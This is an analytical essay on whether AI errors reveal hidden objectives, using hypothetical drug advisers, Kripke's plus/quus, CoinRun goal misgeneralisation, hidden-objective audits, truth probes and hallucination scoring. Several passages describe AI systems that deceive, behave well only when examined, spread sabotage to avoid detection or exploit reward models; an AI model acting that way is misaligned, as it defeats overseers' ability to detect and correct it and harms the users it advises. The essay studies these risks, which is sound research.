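Even when bias comes from pursuing something, consistent errors on each question don't show that the errors on all of them have the same cause. An adviser might always be wrong about three drugs because it relies on an outdated record for the first, confuses the second with a drug of a similar name, and recommends the third because the manufacturer paid for its training. Its error-incoherence is 0, but only one of its errors serves an objective other than the stated one. The calculation adds up the bias on each question without comparing the direction of errors across questions.

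Supporting the idea of a single wrong objective requires a description of that objective that predicts errors on new questions. If the adviser also favoured the same manufacturer's eye drops and cough syrup, that would be much better evidence than the same wrong answer to one question 30 times. The direction of the errors can also be evidence against ignorance, as it is if System B gets every combination with the troublesome drug backwards. A typical run of 1,000 questions includes 20 about that drug, and a system that answered those by coin toss would get them all wrong only about once in a million runs.

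Another commenter under RobertM's post defended the link between consistent failure and a wrong objective. A very capable system with the wrong objective would know the best way to achieve it and would usually take it, so its failures would be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that a system isn't of this kind. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a consistent failure comes from a wrong objective, because consistent failures could also have other causes.

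### Wrong objectives that show up irregularly

Suppose an adviser usually gives the correct answer, but a random 2% of the time it gives whichever answer will sell more of a sponsor's drug, and that answer is always wrong. Its record would look exactly like System A's, with an error-incoherence of 0.98, even though every mistake would serve the sponsor. A high error-incoherence therefore doesn't show that the mistakes serve no objective. Here the sales objective explains the wrong answers better than calling them slips does.

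Randomness can be part of a good strategy. A ticket inspector who boards trains at random is pursuing a single objective, and he would catch fewer people if he were predictable. A commenter under RobertM's post made the same point about games in which the best player has to vary her moves. This matters for error-incoherence only when the variation changes how well an answer does against the target, because a system that varies among equally correct answers has no error to divide up. But a system trying to give some bad advice without attracting attention would have a reason to spread it across its answers.

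RobertM complained that the paper more or less assumes away such deceptive systems. The researcher answered that a deceptive system counts as bias, because it consistently produces an outcome people don't want. That is true if the test includes situations where the system acts on its hidden objective. If the system behaves well whenever it seems to be under examination, the examiner will record no bias from the hidden objective and will calculate error-incoherence from the system's ordinary mistakes.

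The researcher had a stronger reply to a different example. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a far smaller bias of 0.000001, and asked why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. The researcher replied that if such a model did pursue an unintended goal, it would not do so consistently across copies or from day to day. That inconsistency is a real advantage when harm requires sustained effort, as a long fraud does, but it helps little when a single answer can do the harm. For example, if a patient takes two drugs that are dangerous together and the copy she consults doesn't warn her, she is no safer because another copy would have.

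Hägele and colleagues conceded several points. One of them wrote under the post that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They called the measure "incoherence" in their conference abstract and "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. Their revised blog post describes the results as one piece of evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. The post also says that the method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives.

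### Different causes behind the same scatter

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, also on LessWrong, argues that scattered errors have at least three causes. A model may lose track of something important that it read much earlier, or never look for information it could easily have found. It may also take everything into account and still choose badly, because its values are wrong for that kind of case. The post proposes telling these causes apart by intervening. If repeating the important information just before the decision corrects the mistake, the model had lost track of it. If prompting the model to ask for more information corrects the mistake, it had failed to look. If neither works, the mistake would come from its values.

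The post predicts that losing track is the most common cause, but it reports no experiment. The models Everitt and colleagues tested often didn't measure the blocks again even though they could have done so without penalty, which is some evidence of the second cause.

Suppose System A answers questions from a patient's long medical record and errs on 2% of them, when it overlooks a line about kidney disease. If we repeat that line at the end of the question and the errors stop, the system was evidently able to use the information. It is less clear that it was pursuing the right answer all along, as the post assumes when it says that the values in such cases are intact. The reminder may have restored a lapsed pursuit or started a new one. Everitt and colleagues found that even a change of tone can affect effort. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter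 ones when told that its answer didn't matter, though even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could achieve.

A fairer test would also include an irrelevant reminder of the same length and urgency, such as one about the patient's postcode. If System A improved only when the reminder mentioned the kidney disease, it had probably lost track of that detail. If it improved equally with either reminder, it had probably been making less effort than it could.

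## Which objective a record with exceptions supports

Even an examiner who knows exactly when System B goes wrong can describe its objective in two ways. Its objective could be to give correct advice, in which case it fails whenever the troublesome drug comes up, or it could be to give wrong advice about that drug and correct advice about everything else, in which case it never fails. It is hard to say what is wrong with the second description, even though it sounds like a trick.

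### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke set out the best-known version of this problem in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that, going by your past use of "plus", you should have said 5. He suggests that you have always meant *quus*, a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum you have done fits both functions. Appealing to a general procedure you learned, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, doesn't rule out quus. You have only counted heaps up to a certain size, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. He is asking what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus, not how anyone could find out.

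One answer is that you were disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. Kripke objects that addition covers numbers too long for anyone to take in within a lifetime, so nobody has a disposition to give their sums. He also objects that people are disposed to make mistakes, and some reliably forget to carry when they add certain numbers. If they mean whatever function matches their dispositions, then they mean some strange function other than addition and calculate it perfectly, and nobody can ever make a systematic mistake. We could count only the dispositions people have under ideal conditions, but it is hard to say which conditions are ideal without already assuming that people mean addition.

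The objection about error applies to System B, which is disposed to answer wrongly about one drug, much as some people are disposed not to carry when adding. If its dispositions alone settled its objective, the exception would be part of the objective, and no system could have a consistent fault. Kripke argued that whether a machine malfunctions when its gears slip depends on what its designer intended, since another designer might have wanted a machine that behaves in exactly that way. We could likewise use the developers' intentions to decide that System B's wrong answers are errors, but, as with the coin-tossing box, that wouldn't show that the system pursues what they wanted.

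In Kripke's case, your record contains no sums on which plus and quus disagree, but the examiner has seen System B fail. The examiner therefore has to settle both whether System B's objective includes the exceptions already seen and what System B will do with questions nobody has asked. For example, the same record also fits the objective "correct, except about this drug and any drug approved after next January".

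### The score for an objective with an exception

Maximum entropy goal-directedness measures how much better an objective predicts a system's answers than a coin flip does. Both systems score 0.86 bits for the stated objective. If the examiner instead gives a utility of 1 to right answers about ordinary combinations and to wrong answers about combinations with the troublesome drug, System B earns that utility every time. The best model then gives each of System B's answers a probability of 1, so System B scores the maximum for this second objective, which is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit.

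The same change lowers System A's score to about 0.76 bits, because System A gives the answer with a utility of 1 on 98% of ordinary questions but only 2% of questions about the drug, or 96.08% overall. No other objective would raise its score above 0.86 bits. Even with a perfect model of System A, the examiner would have a 2% chance of mispredicting each answer, and that uncertainty takes 0.14 bits off the maximum score whichever objective the examiner tests.

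After a test, the examiner could list the 20 questions System A got wrong as exceptions. This description would fit the test perfectly, but it would score only about 0.76 on a second run of the same questions, because System A would get most of the 20 right and miss others.

System B's perfect score doesn't show that it has the objective with the exception. MacDermott and colleagues found a harmless version of this problem when they widened the goal in CliffWorld, their simulated grid. They used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the wider one did. But the researchers had chosen the policy to be optimal for the wider goal, so the better fit didn't identify the objective behind the policy.

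MacDermott and colleagues mainly deal with utility functions that fit a policy too closely by limiting what the utility can depend on. If it can depend only on whether an answer is correct, there are effectively three utility functions: one that favours correct answers, one that favours wrong ones, and one that is indifferent. None of them depends on the drug, so System B's best score returns to 0.86. But this rules out the objective with the exception and gives no reason to reject it. An examiner who let the utility depend on the drug's name would have to consider that objective again, which illustrates Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely one describes a goal. MacDermott and colleagues also mention penalising complicated utility functions.

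### Whether simplicity favours the stated objective

One can measure an objective's complexity by the number of bits needed to write it down. Suppose System B covers 2,000 drugs. Naming one of them takes about 11 bits, since 2¹¹ is 2,048, and the instruction to answer wrongly about it might take another 20. The description that includes this exception predicts System B's answers better by 0.14 bits per question, so the improvement offsets the extra 31 bits after about 220 questions. After 1,000 questions, the gain in prediction is 141 bits, so simplicity is no reason to leave out the exception.

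By contrast, a list of System A's mistakes is no better than saying that it errs 2% of the time. Picking out 20 questions from 1,000 takes about 138 bits, and specifying that there are 20 takes a few more, which cancels out the 141 bits the list would save.

This calculation favours a description of System B that mentions the drug, but the drug needn't appear in the objective. "It tries to give correct advice, but its information about this drug is wrong" is about as short as "it tries to give correct advice, except about this drug", and both predict the same answers in the test. Most people would prefer the first because they know that databases often contain faulty entries and that developers rarely train a system to give bad advice about one drug. Many would change their minds if they learned that the developer's parent company sold a competing drug and that System B's mistakes steered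 patients towards it, even though the length of each description would stay the same. The case for the stated objective therefore depends more on background knowledge than on simplicity.

Kripke thought that appealing to simplicity did not answer his sceptic. Simplicity may help us choose between two hypotheses about what someone meant, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for the hypotheses to be about. An interpretationist can reply that simplicity is part of what makes an explanation good, so it helps determine which goal the system has. But if two explanations of System B were equally good in every respect, an interpretationist would have to accept that no further fact settles which is right.

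### Moving the coin

Explanations that make the same predictions in a test may make different ones when conditions change. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

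They call this *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. In training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had predicted the agent's success equally well, but their predictions differed once the coin was moved.

Counting the coins alone might not have revealed the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on preventing such failures, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, presumably in many cases because it was in the agent's way. That rate doesn't show that the agent was usually pursuing the coin, since a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may have come from learning to avoid monsters and lava.

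Greater variety in training can prevent the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. System B's fault could have arisen in a similar way. The troublesome drug may have appeared in training only alongside vitamins, with which it is safe. "Give the correct answer" and "say 'safe' whenever this drug appears" would then have received the same reward on every training question. Adding a few dangerous combinations to the training might have been enough to separate them.

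Language models can fail in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model came to pursue the position of the answer. Every training example was factually and logically correct, so a search for errors in the data would have found none.

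In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately build this kind of ambiguity into a model. They first train it on transcripts from several policies, each of which can behave differently depending on the kind of task, so that the model behaves roughly like a mixture of them. Reinforcement learning then selects the policies that earn the most reward on the training tasks. A policy that gave good advice on those tasks and bad advice on all others would lose no reward. The researchers demonstrate failures on tasks that training didn't cover and failures that depend on a change in the model's temporal context. Because they chose the policies themselves, their results show that such failures can happen but not how often ordinary training causes them.

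Moving the coin gives strong evidence against "get the coin", but it doesn't distinguish between "get to the end", "reach the wall" and "keep going right". The examiner would have to change the levels again to separate those, and each change would leave other possibilities.

### How far behaviour can settle the question

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices under new conditions. They assume that the agent acts as if it has an internal model of the world and always takes the action that the model predicts will be best. For their main results, they also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions under the conditions already observed, and that the observer knows the agent's goal. Even under these assumptions, the observer may be unable to predict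 what the agent will do.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease that blood pressure also affects. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. In the original data, 40 in every 100 patients had that level anyway. Treatment 1 works for all 40 of them, and treatment 0 works for 20 of them. Nobody has seen how the other 60 would respond at that level.

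If the AI's internal model predicts that treatment 0 would work for all 60 and treatment 1 for none, the AI expects 80 successes from treatment 0 and 40 from treatment 1. If the model predicts the reverse for those 60, the AI expects 20 successes from treatment 0 and 100 from treatment 1. Both models fit everything the observers have seen, so the observers can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

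The first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling a choice out. In this example, treatment 1 has to do better in its worst case than treatment 0 does in its best case. Let *p* be the share of patients who would have had the fixed blood pressure anyway. If the success rates among those patients stay the same, the observers can rule out treatment 0 when

*p* > 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is more than two-thirds. This makes sense, because the new conditions would then mostly resemble the old ones.

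Observing the agent under several different conditions also helps. But another theorem shows that if the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any choice.

Prediction is harder still when the observer doesn't know the objective, as with System B. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that has learned a proxy, an objective that resembles the one observers can measure but may differ from it. Without an assumption about how the two are related, past behaviour gives no information about the agent's choice in new conditions. Suppose that when a patient recovers, the medical AI's proxy also counts this as a recovery with at least 90% probability. The AI might then expect treatment 0's success rate to be up to 0.64 higher than treatment 1's. This upper limit would be 0.4 if we knew the AI's objective exactly, and 1, the largest difference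 possible, if we knew nothing about how its objective relates to recovery.

These theorems concern what an observer can guarantee, and some possibilities may still be much more likely than others. A shopkeeper adding up a bill has no reason to worry about quus. But any confidence a hospital has about how System B will handle patients unlike those in the test must rest partly on assumptions about System B, such as that it has no hidden objective of selling a drug.

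### Many faults with one cause

An objective with exceptions looks contrived partly because the exceptions seem arbitrary. If System B failed on 12 drugs that seemed unrelated, the objective "correct, except about these 12" would look even more contrived, but it would look less so once someone noticed what the 12 had in common.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. The documents described 52 supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It developed many odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and each habit by itself looked like a separate fault. But the model also showed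 habits from the documents that its training had never rewarded. Unlike a list of the rewarded habits, the objective "do whatever reward models score highly" predicted these too.

The researchers then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective or how it was trained. Three teams found the objective. Between them they used behavioural tests, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it didn't find the objective. Four teams are too few to compare the methods fairly, but the result is what one would expect if many objectives fit the same behaviour.

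*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for exercises of this kind, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers used two methods of instilling the behaviours and two levels of adversarial training. They found that an automated investigator could fail to make good use of a tool's accurate hypotheses about a model's hidden behaviour. Similarly, an examiner might have the right description of System B's objective on a list of possibilities and still fail to pick it out.

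Faults with a common cause also needn't serve a common objective. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes research on *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. The narrow training would explain all the faults, but the model might have either one bad objective or several bad habits. A pharmacist who starts drinking, for example, may misread labels and snap at customers, but not in pursuit of a single aim.

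### Whether a model's internals can decide

If an examiner can't determine System B's objective from its answers, they could examine its internal activity. At any moment, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Several researchers have reported finding a "truth direction" in such spaces, along which true statements separate from false ones. If System B had one, the examiner could check whether System B represented its own wrong answers as false.

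Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have several truth directions, some of which work for almost any subject and some for only one. They trained probes mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, using statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind of statement generally worked well on the others.

The probes did little better than chance on sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user claimed expertise and gave an answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched from its original answer to the user's. Given one honest answer and one sycophantic one, the probes would rank them correctly only about 55% of the time. Yet a single probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, so a general direction did exist. A probe trained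 on other drugs could likewise fail on the one System B gets wrong, even if System B represented the facts about it correctly, so a negative result would be only weak evidence that System B didn't represent them.

A positive result would have problems too, because a model may not use every direction a probe can find. Ying and colleagues shifted the internal activity of a smaller Llama model along the directions they had found and tested it on 1,024 factual questions. Most of the directions specific to one subject slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, while the general direction slightly weakened it. The effects were small and mostly changed how confident the model was rather than which answer it preferred. The researchers suggest that a general direction might help detect false statements even if it has little influence on a model's output.

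So if a probe indicated that System B represented "this drug is safe with warfarin" as false, but System B still answered "safe", that would not be enough to conclude that it was pursuing a wrong answer. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied such disagreements in two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was uncertain, although some earlier researchers had compared such mismatches to deception.

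In other cases, the probe and the model did well on different questions. On science exam questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe's were 88.6%, and a combination of the two reached 90.5%. Confident contradictions were uncommon on two of the three datasets and more common on the third, where the probe also made more errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that most disagreements came from different pathways within the model, not from a hidden intention to answer wrongly. Both models were far weaker than current ones, so this may no longer be typical, but an examiner would still have to rule it out.

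Cappelen and Dever object more generally that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker with a grammar module in her brain who normally produces sentences by rough shortcuts, which the module only occasionally checks and corrects. She is following the rules of grammar, but a scan taken while she speaks would show only the shortcuts. A linguist or her community could even do the checking, and then the rules needn't be in her head at all. They describe this as a non-sceptical reading of Kripke's own solution to his problem, which appeals to a community's practice.

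To show that it isn't sufficient, they imagine that a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina lights up whenever you think about Aristotle. This wouldn't mean you were thinking about Argentina. Someone has to interpret what a scan or probe finds.

This argument works against treating a probe's result as proof, but it is weaker against using the result as evidence. Cappelen and Dever allow that such results, together with further philosophical argument, might support conclusions about thought. An examiner may also be able to use the results without settling what System B thinks. If changing a single stored entry corrected all of System B's answers about the troublesome drug, that would suggest the errors came from faulty information rather than from an objective with an exception, whether or not the entry counted as a belief.

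Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a problem like quus. A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect what experts widely believe, since truth and expert belief agree on nearly every statement in a typical dataset. To tell which it detects, the examiner would have to find statements on which they differ, just as Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin.

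Friedman and Duede also distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes. A pharmacist might treat an unlabelled bottle as dangerous without believing that it is. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what someone accepts can vary with the stakes. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish belief from acceptance, and recommend using internal methods alongside tests of behaviour in many contexts. For example, an examiner could ask System B about the troublesome drug in a pharmacy quiz and then on behalf of a patient, with the same information both times. If it answered correctly in the quiz but wrongly for the patient, faulty information about the drug would not explain the error well.

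## Whether good results in most cases can offset bad ones

Suppose a hospital knows which drug System B gets wrong and why. It still has to decide how much weight to give those wrong answers against the 98% that are right. In an overall score, every right answer makes up for part of a wrong one. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, have argued about whether true beliefs can make up for a false one in the same way.

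### A belief that pays for other beliefs

The best-known case goes back to Roderick Firth. A scientist has concluded after careful thought that God doesn't exist. She wants a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and she is such a bad liar that she could get it only by really believing. With the grant, she would do research that gave her many true beliefs about important questions and corrected many false ones. If she brought herself to believe in God for this reason, would her belief be justified?

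Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, expects most people to say no. This answer is a difficulty for any theory on which we should believe whatever best promotes true beliefs and helps us avoid false ones, because the scientist gives up the truth about one question but gains it about many others. Berker calls such theories teleological, and they correspond to consequentialism in ethics. He argues that most leading epistemologists hold one, often without defending it.

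Berker himself claims that whether someone is justified in believing one thing doesn't depend on whether the belief helps them reach the truth about other things. He calls this the separateness of propositions, after the separateness of persons, a phrase that John Rawls and others used in objecting to utilitarianism. They complained that utilitarians treat harm to one person as if a benefit to someone else could cancel it out. Berker thinks the point about beliefs is firmer, because nearly everyone accepts that some trade-offs between people are right, such as sacrificing one life to save five, while he holds that trade-offs between beliefs are never right.

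A teleologist could reply that only the beliefs a person has now should count, which would exclude the scientist's later discoveries. Berker answers with a paradox of three claims that each seem plausible. You know that exactly one is false, but you give up trying to work out which and go back to believing all three. You then have two true beliefs and one false one at the same moment, so a theory that counts beliefs implies that this is acceptable, although you ought to have suspended judgement.

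If one false belief outweighed two true ones, that would solve this example, but not a paradox of ten claims, nine of them true. Treating a false belief as infinitely bad would solve every such case, but the safest policy would then be to believe nothing. Someone who cared only about gaining true beliefs, on the other hand, could succeed by believing everything. Philosophers usually credit William James with the point that we need both to gain true beliefs and to avoid false ones.

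### Judging the method instead of the belief

Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman did most to develop, is the most prominent teleological theory. In its simplest form, it holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields a high enough proportion of true beliefs. Most reliabilists count only the beliefs that a process produces directly, so the scientist's later discoveries don't count in favour of her belief in God.

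Berker's counterexample to reliabilism closely resembles System B. Suppose that whenever someone considers a whole number, he forms the belief that it isn't prime. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so this process is almost always right over a large enough range. Only about 2% of the numbers up to 10²² are prime, for example, so over that range he would be right about 98% of the time but, like System B, always wrong about one kind of case. Reliabilism seems to imply that his belief that 7 isn't prime is justified, which Berker takes to be plainly false.

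Reliabilists could describe the process more narrowly, as judging small numbers, which is much less reliable. Berker replies that he could construct a similar case for any description they chose. Wyatt's definition of bullshitting had the same problem. Goldman also considered requiring that the person have no other reliable process available that would have prevented the belief. Most people would fail this condition because they can check whether anything divides 7, but Berker stipulates that the person in his example can't.

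With that stipulation, the example is less convincing. If a stranger picks a 22-digit number at random and you can't test it, you have good reason to believe it isn't prime, even if it turns out to be prime. The belief about 7 seems absurd largely because it is so easy to check. A method's overall record can therefore support a belief about a particular case when nothing sets that case apart. But the record supports the belief as evidence that it is true, not because true beliefs about other numbers make up for a false one here. Similarly, 98% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that System B's next answer is right until someone notices that the question mentions the troublesome drug.

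In *No commitment to the truth*, Eder (2020) attributes the problem to the choice of goal. A global goal is to have a large set of beliefs with the best ratio of true to false. A local goal applies to a single proposition, and is to believe it if and only if it is true. Only the global goal leads to trade-offs, because a true belief about chemistry doesn't help achieve the local goal of being right about God. Eder defends a weaker local goal, to believe a proposition only if it is true. She argues that this goal permits us to believe what our evidence supports but doesn't oblige us to. An adviser with only this goal would never be at fault for saying "I don't know", but it might not be very useful.

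### From justified beliefs to pursued objectives

Berker's argument is about justification, and it doesn't carry over to every objective a person or system might have. A chess player who gives up a pawn to win a queen is still trying to win. The scientist, too, could be trying to discover as much as she can when she makes herself believe in God. Her belief would be unjustified, but she would have formed it in pursuit of her objective.

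The argument does carry over to objectives that apply to each case separately, as Eder's local goals do. System B's stated objective is to tell the person asking whether her combination is safe, and a right answer to someone else doesn't further that objective. If the objective were instead to answer as many questions correctly as possible, a wrong answer that made ten right ones possible would serve it. The other 98% may be evidence that System B was trying to answer her correctly, but it can't make up for a lack of trying if her answer was in fact a default or an advertisement.

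Someone can sometimes fall short in one case for the sake of another and still be pursuing the objective in both. Suppose a pharmacist has two patients waiting and time to check only one prescription thoroughly. She may give one patient less attention while still trying to advise both well, but we would expect her to tell that patient she hasn't checked everything.

System B is also probably not making a trade. The scientist's false belief leads her to true ones, but nothing suggests that System B gets other drugs right because it gets this one wrong. If the cause is a missing database entry, adding the entry would correct the answers about this drug and leave the rest unchanged. A shortcut such as classifying drugs by the ending "-olol" does involve a trade, because the same rule that saves time on most questions also causes the mistakes.

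Someone who ascribes objectives only to behaviour as a whole can accept all of this. Berker allows that a philosopher could escape his argument by assessing only a person's entire system of beliefs, but points out that the philosopher could then no longer say what the person should believe in any one case. Likewise, one can still claim that System B's behaviour as a whole aims at correct advice despite the bad cases, but this shouldn't reassure the patient who takes the troublesome drug.

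### Scoring that rewards guessing

AI developers trade off right and wrong answers whenever they choose how to score a model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under this scoring, "I don't know" is never the best response, because even a blind guess might earn a point. A student who guesses at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and a blind guess on a yes-or-no question earns half a point on average.

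Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests of language models and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit. This scoring also affects the models themselves, because developers use test results to choose training data, training methods and which models to release. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds that techniques for reducing made-up answers often lower accuracy too, which discourages developers from adopting them.

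OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the problem with two of the company's own models, both since superseded. These are their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than the other model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. When it answered, it was right about 24% of the time, compared with 46% for the other model. The comparison doesn't show that scoring caused the difference, since the models differ in other ways too, but it does show that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates.

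A model can guess without being indifferent to the truth, because it may be choosing the answer best supported by the information it has. Under accuracy scoring, such a guess serves the global objective of getting as many answers right as possible. But "I don't know" would have been more useful to a user deciding whether to rely on that one answer.

### Putting a price on a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question itself. The examiner chooses a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

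*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying the expected score by (1 − *t*) and simplifying gives *p* − *t*, so answering beats abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 paper). The expected score from answering is then 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points, when the model is 80% sure, and −0.2 when it is 70% sure. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

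On SimpleQA, a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer gives gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini a score of −51. With a penalty of 3, they score −56 and −201. gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, scores higher whenever the penalty exceeds 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04. But at a penalty of 1 or 3, it would have scored higher still by answering nothing, so it was still guessing too often.

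That calculation is a little unfair to both models, because neither was told about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty to be stated so that a model can adjust to it, as students guess more in an exam that doesn't punish mistakes. The same model could then do best at every threshold, whereas a model that suits one hidden penalty will guess too often or too rarely under another.

They also tried a simple way of reducing errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered each question twice independently and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

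The same technique would make System A much safer. Its two answers would both be right 96.04% of the time, both be wrong 0.04% of the time, and disagree the remaining 3.92%. Its error rate would fall by a factor of 50, but its accuracy would also fall, from 98% to 96.04%. System B repeats its mistakes, so its accuracy would stay at 98% and it would rank first by accuracy. If wrong answers were penalized, the technique would raise System A's score once the penalty exceeded 1 point, because when its two answers disagree, the first is as likely to be wrong as right.

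How a stated penalty would affect System B depends on its confidence in its answers about the troublesome drug. If its confidence is only 50% and it answers "safe" by default, any threshold above 0.5 would favor abstaining, which would lose no correct answers. If it is confident and wrong, it would keep answering even at a high threshold.

Penalizing wrong answers also doesn't stop right answers from offsetting them. With a penalty of 3, three right answers still make up for a wrong one, just as enough true claims in Berker's paradox outweigh a false one, however heavily we count it. With an infinite penalty, a model that could never be completely certain would have to abstain from every question. So any scoring rule of this kind that lets an uncertain model answer also lets enough right answers offset a wrong one, and the examiner has to decide how many are enough.

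### When the average turns negative

Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general tests, because the harm depends on the question and on who is asking. Making up the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than making up how many people a lift can carry. A hospital that uses a system for one purpose can better estimate the harm. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors on a question alike, however large or small.

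Suppose each right answer from System A or System B does one unit of good and each wrong answer does *c* units of harm. The net good from 100 typical answers is 98 − 2*c*, which is zero when *c* is 49. If a wrong answer does more harm than that, patients would on average be better off without the system, even though it is right 98% of the time. This is the same calculation as the penalty rule, in which a threshold of 0.98 gives a penalty of 0.98/0.02, or 49.

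Either system could be useful beyond that point, but they would need different changes. Taking the majority of three answers would reduce System A's error rate to 0.12% and raise its break-even point to about 840. This wouldn't help System B, which would have to abstain whenever a question involved the drug it gets wrong. It would then give no wrong answers. Without that change, System B's break-even point depends on how often its users ask about the drug. In a clinic where the drug appears in 10% of questions, the break-even point falls from 49 to 9.

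Some wrong answers also do more harm than others. A needless warning may lead to an extra phone call, while a missed danger may put someone in hospital. Suppose a needless warning does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 60, and System A makes equal numbers of each mistake. Its total for 100 answers is 98 − 1 − 60, or 37. If the troublesome drug is always dangerous and System B always calls it safe, all of System B's mistakes are missed dangers, and its total is 98 − 120, or −22. The two systems are equally accurate, but only System A does more good than harm.

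Even a positive total doesn't show who bears the losses, and the separateness of persons matters here. With System A, every patient takes the same gamble, which is good for each of them as long as *c* is below 49. With System B, patients on the troublesome drug lose every time. Whether a hospital may accept that for the sake of everyone else is an ethical question. Ethics allows some trade-offs between people, but this one is hard to defend once the hospital knows about the pattern, because it could send those patients to a pharmacist and keep the benefit for the rest.

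### When an average is good enough

Judging a system by its average behavior is sometimes reasonable. Paul Christiano, in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. All that matters then is how the system behaves on average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The definition excludes cases in which a few bad decisions do irreversible harm, including any in which AI systems quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources from people.

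Christiano introduces the condition to make a research problem easier and doesn't claim that it holds in the real world. Under it, developers don't need to foresee every difficult input, because they can train the system on the decisions that come up. When new kinds of input appear, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the total loss becomes large.

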